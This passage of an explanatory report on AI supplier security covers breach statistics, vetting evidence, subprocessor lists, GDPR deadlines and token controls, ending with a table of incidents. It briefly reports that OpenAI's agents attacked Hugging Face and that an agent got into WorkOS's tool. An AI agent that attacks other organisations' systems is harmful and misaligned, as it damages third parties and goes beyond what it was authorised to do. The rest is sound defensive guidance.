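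None of this was a supplier compromise like the Mixpanel or Drift cases. Nobody is reported to have broken into Irregular, and Irregular has no evidence that any customer's systems were breached or data leaked. OpenAI treats its agents' July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face as a separate incident.

But it does show how a shared supplier can spread one mistake. Four companies each designing their own tests would have been very unlikely to pick the same unlucky name. Sharing also helped with the repair, because once one customer had worked through the problem with Irregular, the supplier could switch off the faulty test for all of them.

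### How many breaches involve a third party

Third parties are involved in a growing share of the data breaches that the telecoms company Verizon studies each year. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reports that the share doubled from 15 to 30 percent in the 2025 edition. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) puts it at 48 percent in the 2026 edition.

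The share of breaches with third-party involvement rose by 60 percent, from 30 to 48 percent of all breaches. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* describes this as a 60 percent increase in breaches with third-party involvement. That is a different claim, because the share would also rise if the number of such breaches stayed the same and other kinds became rarer.

"Involved" can cover a lot. For the 2025 figure, third parties included suppliers, hosting partners and IT support providers, according to Tech.co's *Verizon Study*. Verizon's own examples that year included attackers reusing stolen credentials in a third party's environment, which doesn't require a break-in at the third party. An invented set of 100 breaches shows how much the definition matters:

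| What counts as third-party involvement | Breaches counted |
|---|---|
| The thief came through a supplier's systems or used credentials stolen from it | 12 |
| The above, plus logins to a supplier's service with the customer's own stolen password | 20 |
| All of the above, plus flaws in software bought from a supplier | 45 |

The share nearly quadruples even though the number of breaches stays the same. The widest definition would include the MOVEit thefts, in which the attackers broke into customers' copies of the program rather than into its maker's systems. The share under that definition would also depend on how often attackers exploit software flaws, which Verizon (2026) reports became the most common way in for the first time, at 31 percent of breaches. The rise from 30 to 48 percent is therefore good evidence of a growing supplier problem only if Verizon counted the same things in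 both years.

Tarrow also can't use 48 percent as its own risk. To estimate that risk, it would also need to know how often companies like it suffer any breach. If one in 20 did each year, Tarrow's chance of a breach involving a third party would be 2.4 percent a year, across all its suppliers together. The 2026 edition uses data from 2025, so it covers the period of the Drift thefts but not the breaches at Klue, Fireworks or WorkOS.

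## How suppliers are vetted before and after signing

Vetting means finding out what each supplier holds and agreeing in advance what it must do after a break-in. Tarrow can do both even though it can't predict from industry figures which of its suppliers will be compromised next. Vetting starts before Tarrow signs the contract and should continue until the supplier has deleted its last copy of Tarrow's data.

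AI companies vet suppliers too. OpenAI has standard terms for its own suppliers, but a small customer like Tarrow usually has to accept whatever terms OpenAI offers.

### Listing suppliers and ranking them

Tarrow should start with its invoices, but these leave out free tools such as the one attackers used to reach Vercel. So it should also check which applications its staff have connected to work accounts, which scripts its website loads and which packages its programs install.

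The company then ranks its suppliers by what an attacker could take or do through each one, regardless of how much it pays them. A supplier of office plants, for example, needs no security review.

NIST SP 800-161, the US standards agency's guidance on supply-chain security, advises organisations to identify their most critical suppliers, examine those more closely and pass security requirements down to the suppliers' own suppliers. NIST wrote it mainly for federal agencies, but private companies can choose to follow it.

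### What each kind of evidence shows

| Evidence | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The supplier's description of its own security | Anything the customer didn't ask, and careless or false answers |
| SOC 2 Type I report | An auditor's opinion that the controls were suitably designed on a certain date | Whether staff followed them afterwards |
| SOC 2 Type II report | An auditor's opinion that the controls also worked over a period, often six to twelve months | Products outside the audit, and changes since it ended |
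| ISO 27001 certificate | The supplier has a working programme for managing security risks | How well any one system is protected |
| ISO 42001 certificate | The supplier has a similar programme for developing and using AI responsibly | Most of what protects a stored key |
| Penetration test | What hired testers managed to break into | Flaws they missed, and systems they were not asked to test |
| Outside security rating | Faults visible from the internet, such as outdated servers | Almost everything behind a login |

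A SOC 2 report must cover security and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The inference provider Baseten covered all five criteria in its Type I report, and the auditor found its controls "suitably designed" with no exceptions. A customer should still check which products the auditor examined, when the period ended and whether the audit left out the supplier's hosting companies.

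Fireworks AI lists a SOC 2 Type II report and certificates for ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, and says its own vendors undergo "rigorous due diligence". Attackers still broke in twice in October 2026, the second time through a company that hosted some of its machines. The auditors may have been right, because a company can follow all its controls and also keep customers' keys where someone with a stolen internal credential can reach them.

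Penetration tests can also miss flaws. Paradox's testers did not find the one that exposed McDonald's job applicants' data, so a customer learns more from a summary of what the testers covered than from knowing only that a test took place.

### Whether ratings and questionnaires predict breaches

Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tested the idea behind outside ratings in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015). They collected 258 measurements of organisations' networks that anyone could make from outside, such as misconfigured servers and outgoing spam. Using more than 1,000 incidents from 2013 and 2014, they trained a program to predict which organisations would have a reported security incident. It flagged 90 percent of the victims and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others.

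That is a strong result, but most flagged suppliers would still be false alarms. Suppose a rating works equally well on 1,000 suppliers, of which 20 will be compromised this year:

| | Will be compromised | Will not be |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 |

About 16 percent of the flagged suppliers (18 of 116) would be compromised, compared with about 0.2 percent of the unflagged ones. A flag would therefore be a strong reason to ask more questions, but a customer that dropped all 116 suppliers would lose 98 that were not compromised.

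The method may work less well for today's AI suppliers. Many run on rented cloud machines, where an outsider can't easily tell whose network a fault is in. An outside scan also would not have found the customers' keys stored at Fireworks.

There is less research on questionnaires. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their insurance claims. Clients that systematically removed unsafe settings from their computers were about six times less likely to have had an incident. Those that used multi-factor authentication throughout were only 1.4 times less likely.

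This suggests that answers about specific practices can be informative. But careful companies probably do many things well, so the practice may not explain the whole difference. Insurance buyers also risk losing their cover if they answer falsely, while suppliers fill in questionnaires to win a sale.

### Three subprocessor lists

A customer can identify many of its suppliers' suppliers from the lists of subprocessors that its suppliers publish. OpenAI's list dates from 9 July 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, captured Anthropic's list on 21 July. Baseten's trust centre shows its main subprocessors and recent additions.

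| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Baseten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside companies | 19 | 20 | At least seven |
| What most of them do | Computing and customer support | Computing, customer support, fraud checks, web search | Computing |
| Others of note | Content moderation, data warehousing, logins | Billing, analytics and email, identity checks | Logins, customer support, storage of datasets and models |
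| How customers learn of changes | Notices, for those who sign up | A news feed, for those who subscribe | Notices in the trust centre |
| Time to object | 30 days | 15 days | 10 days |

All three use Amazon, Google and WorkOS. A customer of all three that had compared the lists before October would have known to ask each about the WorkOS breach.

Anthropic's subprocessor list covers both its consumer and business products, which may be why it includes billing and analytics companies while OpenAI's does not. The list had 18 companies on 10 June, according to StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors* (2026). The two added by 21 July, Persona and Yoti, check the identities of people using Claude's consumer plans. StackPosture notes that companies typically overwrite these lists, so customers can save copies to track changes.

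Some suppliers never appear on a company's list of subprocessors. OpenAI's list, which left out Mixpanel, covers only data handled on customers' behalf. Unlap's *Subprocessors* (2026) has the same limit, so it omits some analytics, billing and support companies. VESSL AI, which rents out computing power, publishes a separate list of such suppliers, but its contract doesn't require it to announce when they change.

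Hosting companies can also be missing from subprocessor lists. Under Baseten's *Terms and Conditions*, companies that supply machines or data centres aren't subprocessors unless they have "logical access" to customers' personal data, meaning they can reach it through software. Baseten will give customers a list of the main ones on request. The exclusion is reasonable for a landlord who only supplies the building, but the second Fireworks break-in is a good reason to ask for the list.

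The lists can still help customers trace a breach. Zapier (2026), which connects business applications, named Fireworks in its list of 26 May. Zapier customers who read the news in October could have asked whether Fireworks held any of their data.

### Agreeing terms

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company that decides why and how to use personal data is a controller, and a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf is a processor. Tarrow is the controller of its customers' support chats, and its inference provider is a processor.

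Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor needs the controller's written permission to use subprocessors. If the permission is general, the processor must announce changes so that the controller can object. It must impose the same data protection duties on each subprocessor, and it remains fully liable to the controller if the subprocessor fails to meet them. The contract must also provide for audits and for returning or deleting the data when the service ends.

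Article 28 doesn't let the controller veto the supplier's plans. Anthropic's customers can object to a new subprocessor on reasonable privacy or security grounds, and the two sides then look for a solution. If a customer says nothing for 15 days, Anthropic can treat the silence as agreement. A customer that isn't signed up for notices could therefore accept a new subprocessor without knowing it.

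OpenAI's *Supplier Data Processing Addendum* (2023) contains the terms it asks of its own suppliers. They are stricter in several ways than those that Anthropic, in the February 2025 version of its addendum (since revised), and Baseten offer their customers:

| | OpenAI's suppliers | Anthropic, to customers | Baseten, to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a breach | 48 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours |
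| What counts as a breach | Compromise of OpenAI's data or of systems that handle or protect it | A breach of Anthropic's security that affects customers' personal data | A breach of Baseten's security that affects customers' personal data |
| Audits | When the law requires one or OpenAI suspects a violation; the supplier helps free of charge | A SOC 2 report on request; the customer usually pays for its own audit | A SOC 2 report first; the customer pays for Baseten's help with any further audit |
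| Deletion at the end | On request or when the contract ends, with written confirmation | Within 30 days, with exceptions | After a 30-day period for retrieving data |

All three deadlines are 48 hours, but the event in the second row determines when the 48 hours begin. Suppose an intruder gets into a supplier's key store on Monday and the supplier needs until Friday to learn whose data the intruder took. Under OpenAI's terms, the supplier must report the compromised system by Wednesday. Under the other two, it could argue that the 48 hours started on Friday.

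A supplier can report a breach quickly and still be slow to provide details. OpenAI's supplier terms set no fixed deadline for handing over stolen records. Mixpanel took 16 days to do so, though it isn't public whether it had signed those terms.

### When the 72 hours start

Article 33 of the GDPR requires a controller to report a personal data breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A processor must tell the controller "without undue delay". The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's regulators, says in its guidelines that the controller counts as aware once the processor has informed it.

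If Tarrow has customers in the EU and a 48-hour clause with its inference provider, the latest dates would be:

1. At 9 am on Monday, the provider discovers that someone has copied Tarrow's support chats.
2. By 9 am on Wednesday, it must tell Tarrow.
3. By 9 am on Saturday, Tarrow must tell the regulator.

The regulator could therefore hear about the theft five days after the provider did. If the break-in was at the provider's hosting company, which also had 48 hours to report it, the delay could be a week. Tarrow doesn't need the full facts by Saturday, because Article 33 lets it send them in stages. If the theft is likely to put customers at high risk, Tarrow must also tell them without undue delay.

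Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU have further duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. They must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For services that support critical or important functions, they need audit rights and a plan for leaving the supplier. They must report a major incident to their regulator within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A bank therefore has good reason to ask an AI company for faster notice than Tarrow gets, and it can cite DORA to support the request.

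### An assessment of an inference provider

Suppose Tarrow is considering Corvane, an invented inference provider. Corvane has a SOC 2 Type II report with no exceptions and offers zero data retention. It states in Tarrow's usual questionnaire that it encrypts stored data, requires multi-factor authentication and doesn't keep live prompts. All of this is true, and a busy reviewer could approve Corvane the same afternoon.

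But Corvane also stores the keys that customers use in evaluation jobs, and records of what their AI agents do. More specific questions would bring this out:

| Tarrow's question | Corvane's answer | What Tarrow learns |
|---|---|---|
| What do you store for each product, and for how long? | Agent records for 30 days; evaluation keys until the customer deletes them | The promise about live prompts covers only part of the service |
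| Do agent records include the results of tool calls? | Yes, in full | They could contain customers' orders, or a password |
| Who or what can decrypt our keys? | One internal account can decrypt every customer's | A single stolen credential could expose them all |
| Did your auditor examine the evaluation service? | No, it launched after the audit period | The clean report says nothing about where the keys are |
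| How quickly could you list our keys after a break-in? | We would have to search for them | A warning might arrive too late |
| Do your development machines hold customer data? | Sometimes, for finding faults | An intruder could avoid the better-protected live service |

Corvane might still have passed even if the auditor had examined the evaluation service, because an auditor can confirm that only approved accounts decrypt keys without asking whether Corvane needs Tarrow's key.

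Tarrow could still use Corvane. It could score the test answers on its own machines, so that Corvane never needs the OpenAI key, and switch off agent records. It should also ask for a contract that treats a compromise of any system holding Tarrow's keys as a breach. If Corvane refuses all three, that is a much better reason to reject it than a missing certificate.

### What zero data retention leaves uncovered

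Corvane's promise is typical in covering only some of its products. LiveKit, which supplies tools for voice agents, writes that zero data retention "is not a certification or a standard test". Each company defines it for itself, and the exceptions are often in the technical documentation:

- **Stored conversations.** Fireworks AI's *Zero data retention* excludes its Responses API, a way of sending requests that by default stores prompts, answers and tool calls for up to 30 days. Customers can turn this off.
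- **Large files of requests.** Fireworks' exclusion also covers batch jobs, which need a stored dataset. Mistral AI's *Zero data retention* applies only to supported requests that don't need anything stored afterwards.
- **Added features.** In Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, customers are warned that they can't disable storage if they use Google Maps to inform the model's answers.
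- **Safety checks.** OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for review and legally required reporting, as it explains in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

Fireworks AI writes in its security overview that its approach ensures "sensitive training data never persists on our platform". But the company's *Secure Training* document describes a managed service that stores uploaded datasets until customers delete them, and keeps logs and intermediate versions of the model for 30 days. Other options leave the dataset with the customer. A buyer who read only the overview could easily upload support chats to the managed service and assume Fireworks would not keep them.

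Zero data retention also does little to reduce the number of suppliers involved. Of the 19 companies on OpenAI's list, 17 can handle data from its API, and zero data retention removes only three of them: Snowflake, Confluent and Cinder. Most of the rest provide computing power, or see data only if a customer asks for support.

OpenAI is also testing a system that looks for misuse across several requests without showing the content to OpenAI staff. In one version, the content stays on machines the customer controls. This keeps it away from anyone who breaks into OpenAI's systems, but gives the customer another store of conversations to protect.

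### Monitoring suppliers and leaving them

After signing, Tarrow should read new audit reports and subprocessor announcements, and repeat its questions when a supplier adds a feature. Baseten published four announcements between 15 October and 6 November 2026. One named Hugging Face as a place to store datasets and models. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

Another update, published on 4 November, added providers for a new product called Sandboxes, effective the same day. Baseten's terms require it to give at least 15 days' notice before engaging a new subprocessor. Baseten may have told customers earlier another way, and customers who didn't use Sandboxes may have been unaffected. But a customer that checks its suppliers once a year would have had no chance to ask about the new providers before they were added.

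When Tarrow leaves a supplier, it should first cancel every token and key, because it can do that without the supplier. SpyCloud had stopped using Drift before the 2025 thefts, but Drift still had access to SpyCloud's Salesforce data. Tarrow can then export anything it needs and ask in writing for its data to be deleted, including copies held by subprocessors.

OpenAI asks its suppliers to make deleted data permanently unrecoverable and to certify that they have done so. The certificate is only the supplier's word, but it is useful, mainly because someone at the supplier has to check before signing and because Tarrow has a stronger legal claim if the data later turns up. Tarrow should also ask about exceptions. Anthropic's terms, for example, allow it to keep data needed to resolve a dispute or combat harmful use.

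### Whether vetting is only paperwork

Critics argue that vetting mostly produces documents. Customers send long questionnaires, suppliers paste in the same answers each time, and both sides file the result. Fireworks could have satisfied most checklists. The work also takes time away from fixing known problems, and small suppliers may work on getting certificates when they could be removing old keys.

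Much of this is right. A second questionnaire about password rules would not have protected Uber's data, which was exposed through a valid credential that Uber had given to Fireworks. Tarrow would do better to skip the questionnaire for low-risk suppliers and spend the time on the few suppliers that hold keys or customers' messages.

But vetting also lets a customer settle terms that are very hard to arrange during a breach. Before signing, Tarrow can refuse to hand over a key, ask to be told of any breach within 24 hours, and agree how it will get its data back. After signing, the supplier has little reason to accept new terms, and during a breach its staff may be too busy to answer.

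These agreements also need testing, and David advises companies to practise cutting a supplier off quickly. Tarrow could disconnect Corvane for an hour on a quiet morning and see what stops working. If the refund assistant fails and nobody knows how to switch to another provider, Tarrow's exit plan isn't ready, whatever the contract allows.

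## Technical limits on what a compromised supplier can reach

Even if Tarrow vets its suppliers well, one of them may still lose a token. Tarrow should assume its connector company will, and decide now what a thief could do with it.

### Narrow scopes and short lifetimes

Tarrow's refund assistant needs to read orders. If the connector's token covers only orders, an attacker who steals the token can't use it to read support cases or the sales team's contacts. At Cloudflare, Drift had wider access, which let an attacker take support cases.

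A narrow scope doesn't protect the data inside it. The thief can still copy every order, because the assistant might need any of them. Tarrow could build a small service that releases only the logged-in customer's orders, but that takes more work than clicking "connect".

An access token that expires after an hour is useless to a thief who finds it in last week's log. A short lifetime does much less against a thief who also has the refresh token, or one who is ready to use the access token immediately, since the main export of Cloudflare's support cases took just over three minutes.

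### Refresh-token rotation

With rotation, the CRM replaces the refresh token every time the connector uses it, and a stolen copy soon causes a conflict:

1. A thief copies refresh token A from the connector's database.
2. The thief uses A before the connector does. The CRM cancels A and gives the thief an access token and refresh token B.
3. An hour later, the connector presents A.
4. A second use of A means that two parties have copies. The CRM can't tell which is the thief, so it cancels B as well and cuts off both.
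5. Tarrow's administrator has to approve the connector again. The thief's last access token may work until it expires.

The conflict arises only if the connector is still in use. If Tarrow has abandoned it, no one else is using the token and the thief can keep renewing it. Expiring idle tokens doesn't solve this, because the thief's use keeps the token from being idle. Rotation also fails against an intruder who stays inside the connector's systems and copies each new token as it arrives.

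Token rotation works best against old copies of tokens. The tokens in the Gainsight file dated from 2017 to 2023, and rotation would have cancelled each one at Gainsight's next refresh.

Salesforce now requires rotation for apps that connect to more than two customers' live accounts. Its *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* also requires a 30-day limit on idle refresh tokens, a list of internet addresses that may use them, and protection for the one-time code in the approval step. Suppliers that don't comply can lose their connection or their place in Salesforce's marketplace.

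The page gives a deadline of 11 May 2026, but that seems to have been postponed. Lightico (2026), whose software connects to Salesforce, told customers the deadline was 25 June. The electronic-signature company Docusign (2026) was still introducing the controls in early August. The Klue thefts began on 11 June, between the two deadlines.

### Address restrictions, and why Okta escaped

A CRM can also refuse a token unless the request comes from an IP address the supplier has declared. Okta and Zscaler both used Drift, and the thief had a working token for each.

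Okta allowed connections to its Salesforce account only from approved IP addresses. After hearing about the thefts, it searched its logs and found attempts to use a Drift token on the account, which had all failed because they came from an unapproved address. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this restriction the most important control in preventing a breach.

Zscaler, which lost customer data, had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons but left the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reports that Zscaler received Salesforce's first alert a week after the thefts ended. Zscaler told CyberScoop that it had learned the importance of limiting IP addresses.

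Okta sells login security and benefits from this story, but it also checked the attempts against Google's published list of the thief's IP addresses. I find its account convincing, but it shows only that the restriction stopped a thief who had hundreds of easier targets and didn't persist. The attempts came in a short burst, and Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, thinks a single script tried all the victims.

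No other Drift customer discussed here credits the same control. Elastic didn't explain why its Salesforce account was untouched, and Sophos' *Advisory* (2025) covers two companies that had no live Drift connection to Salesforce. Okta also escaped the Gainsight thefts, and its *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) again credits its controls. This time Okta doesn't describe a blocked attempt, so perhaps nobody tried to access its data.

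Accepting requests only from a supplier's network addresses fails if the attacker works from inside that network. The intruder who read Uber's driving licences used routes that Uber had approved for Fireworks. The thief in the Drift case had been inside Drift's cloud, and might have been able to send requests from there if enough customers had blocked outside addresses.

An approved range of IP addresses can also be too wide. Cloudflare traced the thief's early visits to an address in Amazon's cloud, where Drift also ran. A customer that had approved all of Amazon's addresses would have let the thief in. Salesforce limits the compulsory list to 256 addresses per app, too few to cover Amazon's cloud.

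But Salesforce's compulsory list applies only when an app uses a refresh token. A stolen access token still works from anywhere until it expires, unless the customer adds its own restriction, as Okta did. Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) found that the Klue thieves used refresh tokens in only some of the affected accounts, so the compulsory list alone might not have kept them out of the others.

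Setting up these restrictions can take days or weeks of testing, according to Bradbury, and many online services don't offer them at all.

### Tokens that need a key

Two standards tie a token to a private key that the connector never sends, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

With mutual TLS, as specified in the IETF's RFC 8705, the connector identifies itself with a certificate whenever it opens an encrypted connection. The system that issues the token records a fingerprint of the connector's public key, and the CRM compares that fingerprint with the key used on each later connection.

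The other standard, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues), has the connector sign each request instead. The signature covers the request's destination, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The CRM rejects any request whose signature doesn't match the key. A thief who has copied only a database of tokens can't produce a matching signature.

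Bradbury argues that DPoP could have prevented the central problem in the Drift thefts. That depends on where Drift would have kept its keys, because the thief could have taken both the keys and the tokens if they had been stored together.

Drift could have kept the keys in a hardware module that never releases them. An intruder running code on its servers could still use the module to sign requests, but only while those servers were online. Fett and colleagues warn that such an intruder can sign requests in advance for later use. The CRM can prevent this by requiring each signature to include a value that the CRM recently chose.

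Suppliers that run on servers face a further gap. DPoP ties a refresh token to the key only for apps that have no credentials of their own, such as phone apps, while a server's refresh token depends on the server's own credentials. If the connector uses a simple secret, a thief who has both the secret and the refresh token could get a new access token tied to the thief's own key. Mutual TLS closes this gap if the connector also identifies itself with its certificate when refreshing.

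### Leaving less to steal

None of these token controls protects data the supplier already holds. If Tarrow sends suppliers random numbers instead of customers' names, it should use different numbers for its analytics service and its survey company. Otherwise, a thief who stole both files could match them up.

Support desks can remove secrets before saving a case. When Cloudflare searched its stolen cases, it looked for the known formats of its own tokens and for strings random enough to be keys. A company like Pellow, whose support cases contained Tarrow's Amazon key, could run the same search on each new case and mask what it finds. The search would miss ordinary-looking passwords. It would also mask some harmless file hashes, but a support engineer can ask for those again.

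Tarrow can redact its coding agents' traces more exactly because it already has a list of its environment variables. Before saving a trace, its program can replace any text that matches one of those variables' values. This method misses secrets the agent finds elsewhere, such as in an old file.

Separate storage stops a stolen key from opening another supplier's data, as it did at Uber. The key still opens everything in its own storage area, so early deletion matters too. If Tarrow sends its inference provider 1,000 chats a day and the provider deletes each one after 30 days, it holds 30,000 at any time. Without deletion, it would hold 730,000 after two years.

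Most of the traces stolen from Cursor in 2026 dated from 2025. Deleting traces after six months would have removed most of them, but it would also have left Cursor's engineers with fewer old sessions to learn from.

### Noticing misuse of a valid credential

A thief with a working token sets off no login alarm, so Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) recommends alerts for changes in what an app does, such as connecting from a new address or reading a type of record it has not read before.

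Request volume and failures are also clues. Datadog saw the Klue thieves send bursts of read requests across many types of record. Many failed because the tables were too large or the account couldn't read them. An integration that has run the same few queries for a year rarely behaves this way. Microsoft and Datadog both sell monitoring, but customers with access to Salesforce's own logs can see the clues there.

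At Cloudflare, the thief took a first batch of case data about 21 hours after first logging in, and the main export came more than three days later. An alert about the new address could have prevented both if someone had acted on it within those 21 hours.

Such alerts also go off when a supplier moves to new servers. If that happens every month, staff may stop reading them. Suppliers can help by announcing new addresses in advance.

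### One hour or ten days

Suppose Tarrow's CRM holds 3 million records and a thief has the connector's token. Tarrow might cut off the connector after an hour, or after ten days, which is about how long the Drift thefts lasted.

How much difference this makes depends on how fast the thief can copy. Hackread's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Hits Customer Data* cites the security firm ReliaQuest's finding that the thieves sent nearly 1,000 queries in 15 minutes. Salesforce returns at most 2,000 records per request, so that pace could in theory yield 8 million records an hour. The real figure was probably lower, since some requests fail and others return few records. Suppose instead that Tarrow caps the connector at 50,000 records an hour, which is still far more than a refund assistant needs:

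| Tarrow cuts the connector off after | With the cap | Without the cap, at 8 million an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 50,000 records stolen, under 2 percent | All 3 million stolen, within 23 minutes |
| Ten days | All 3 million stolen, within 60 hours | All 3 million stolen, within 23 minutes |

A one-hour response saves almost all the records if the cap is in place, but none otherwise. The cap doesn't help on its own either, because an attacker copying 50,000 records an hour can copy 12 million in ten days. Tarrow needs both, and the cap is probably easier to arrange than a team that can always respond within an hour.

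### Cutting a supplier off

To respond within an hour, Tarrow needs an inventory of its tokens and keys that records who approved each one, what it can read, when someone last used it and how to cancel it. Microsoft suggests looking for apps that nobody has used for 90 days. That check wouldn't have flagged Zscaler's Drift token in August, because the company had stopped using it only about a month earlier.

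Suppliers need the same inventory. Intruders got into Klue with a credential for an abandoned prototype, then added code that collected customers' tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected*.

Salesforce announced in *Get Ready* (2025) that from September 2025 it would block most users from using apps that their company hadn't installed, which makes new connections easier to track. Users who had already approved an app could generally keep using it, so companies still need to review old connections.

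Tarrow shouldn't rely on the connector company to cut off access. Klue noticed the intrusion on 12 June and removed its Salesforce access that day, but didn't revoke all customers' credentials until the 13th. The platform can also disable a connector for all its customers, as Salesforce did with the Klue app, but a customer can't count on the platform to act within an hour.

The engineer on duty must also be allowed to switch off the connector. If an alert arrives at 3 am on a Sunday, they shouldn't have to find the head of sales first. A rehearsal like the one suggested for Corvane would settle who has this authority. It also helps if the refund assistant hands customers to a person when it can't read their orders, because an engineer who expects the assistant to fail will hesitate to switch off the connector.

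### The main incidents against these controls

The verdicts below are my own judgements about the attacks as they happened, and a thief blocked by one control might have found another way. "Token and key limits" covers scopes, lifetimes, rotation, approved addresses, key-bound tokens and spending caps.

| Incident | Token and key limits | Less data, fewer secrets | Faster detection and cut-off | Main uncertainty |
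|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel, 2025 | Would not have helped: the intruder exported a copy that Mixpanel held | Would have reduced it: user IDs without names or emails | Would not have helped OpenAI, which heard after the export | Whether an alert at Mixpanel could have interrupted the export |
| Drift, 2025 | Would have stopped it: Okta's address restriction did | Would have reduced it: fewer keys in support cases | Would have reduced it: Cloudflare's main loss came days after the first login | Whether the thief could have used Drift's own addresses |
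| Gainsight, 2025 | Would have stopped it: rotation cancels old copies | Would have reduced it: less for each token to read | Would have reduced it: the thieves tested tokens 25 days before reading data | Where and when the tokens leaked |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Would have reduced it: short-lived keys are worth less once stolen | Would have reduced it: fewer secrets within the package's reach | Would have reduced it: victims could have replaced keys before thieves used them | How the thieves used most of the keys |
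| Context.ai and Vercel, 2026 | Would have reduced it: the employee had granted every permission | Would have reduced it: fewer readable environment variables | Would have reduced it: Context.ai found the intruder weeks before it learned of the token theft | How the intruder got from a token to a whole account |
| Klue, 2026 | Would have reduced it: the queries came from outside addresses | Would have reduced it: less sales data within Klue's reach | Would have reduced it: some thefts lasted over six hours | Whether the thieves could have sent queries from inside Klue |
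| Uber, through Fireworks, 2026 | Would not have helped: the intruder used approved routes | Would have reduced it: earlier deletion of licence images | Would have stopped it: Fireworks found the misuse a day before the images were read | Whether Fireworks knew by then that Uber's storage was at risk |
| Cursor, through Fireworks, 2026 | Would have reduced it: an address restriction might have blocked the stolen key | Would have reduced it: no credentials in the traces to use next | Would have reduced it: Cursor could have replaced the exposed credentials sooner | Where the attacker connected from |
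| Notion, through Fireworks, 2026 | Would not have helped: the transcripts were at Fireworks | Would have reduced it: earlier deletion of transcripts | Would not have helped: the theft came before the first warning | How old the transcripts were |
| OpenCode Console, 2026 | Would have reduced it: spending limits cap the bill | Would have stopped it: no keys left on the retiring system | Would have reduced it: some usage alerts came before OpenCode's notice | How the intruder got in, and whether the newer system was also open |
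| WorkOS, 2026 | Would have stopped it: the tool accepted a weak credential from any address | Would have reduced it: fewer call and support excerpts in the tool | Would have reduced it: the bulk copying came five days after the first visit | Whether the agent would have found another way in |
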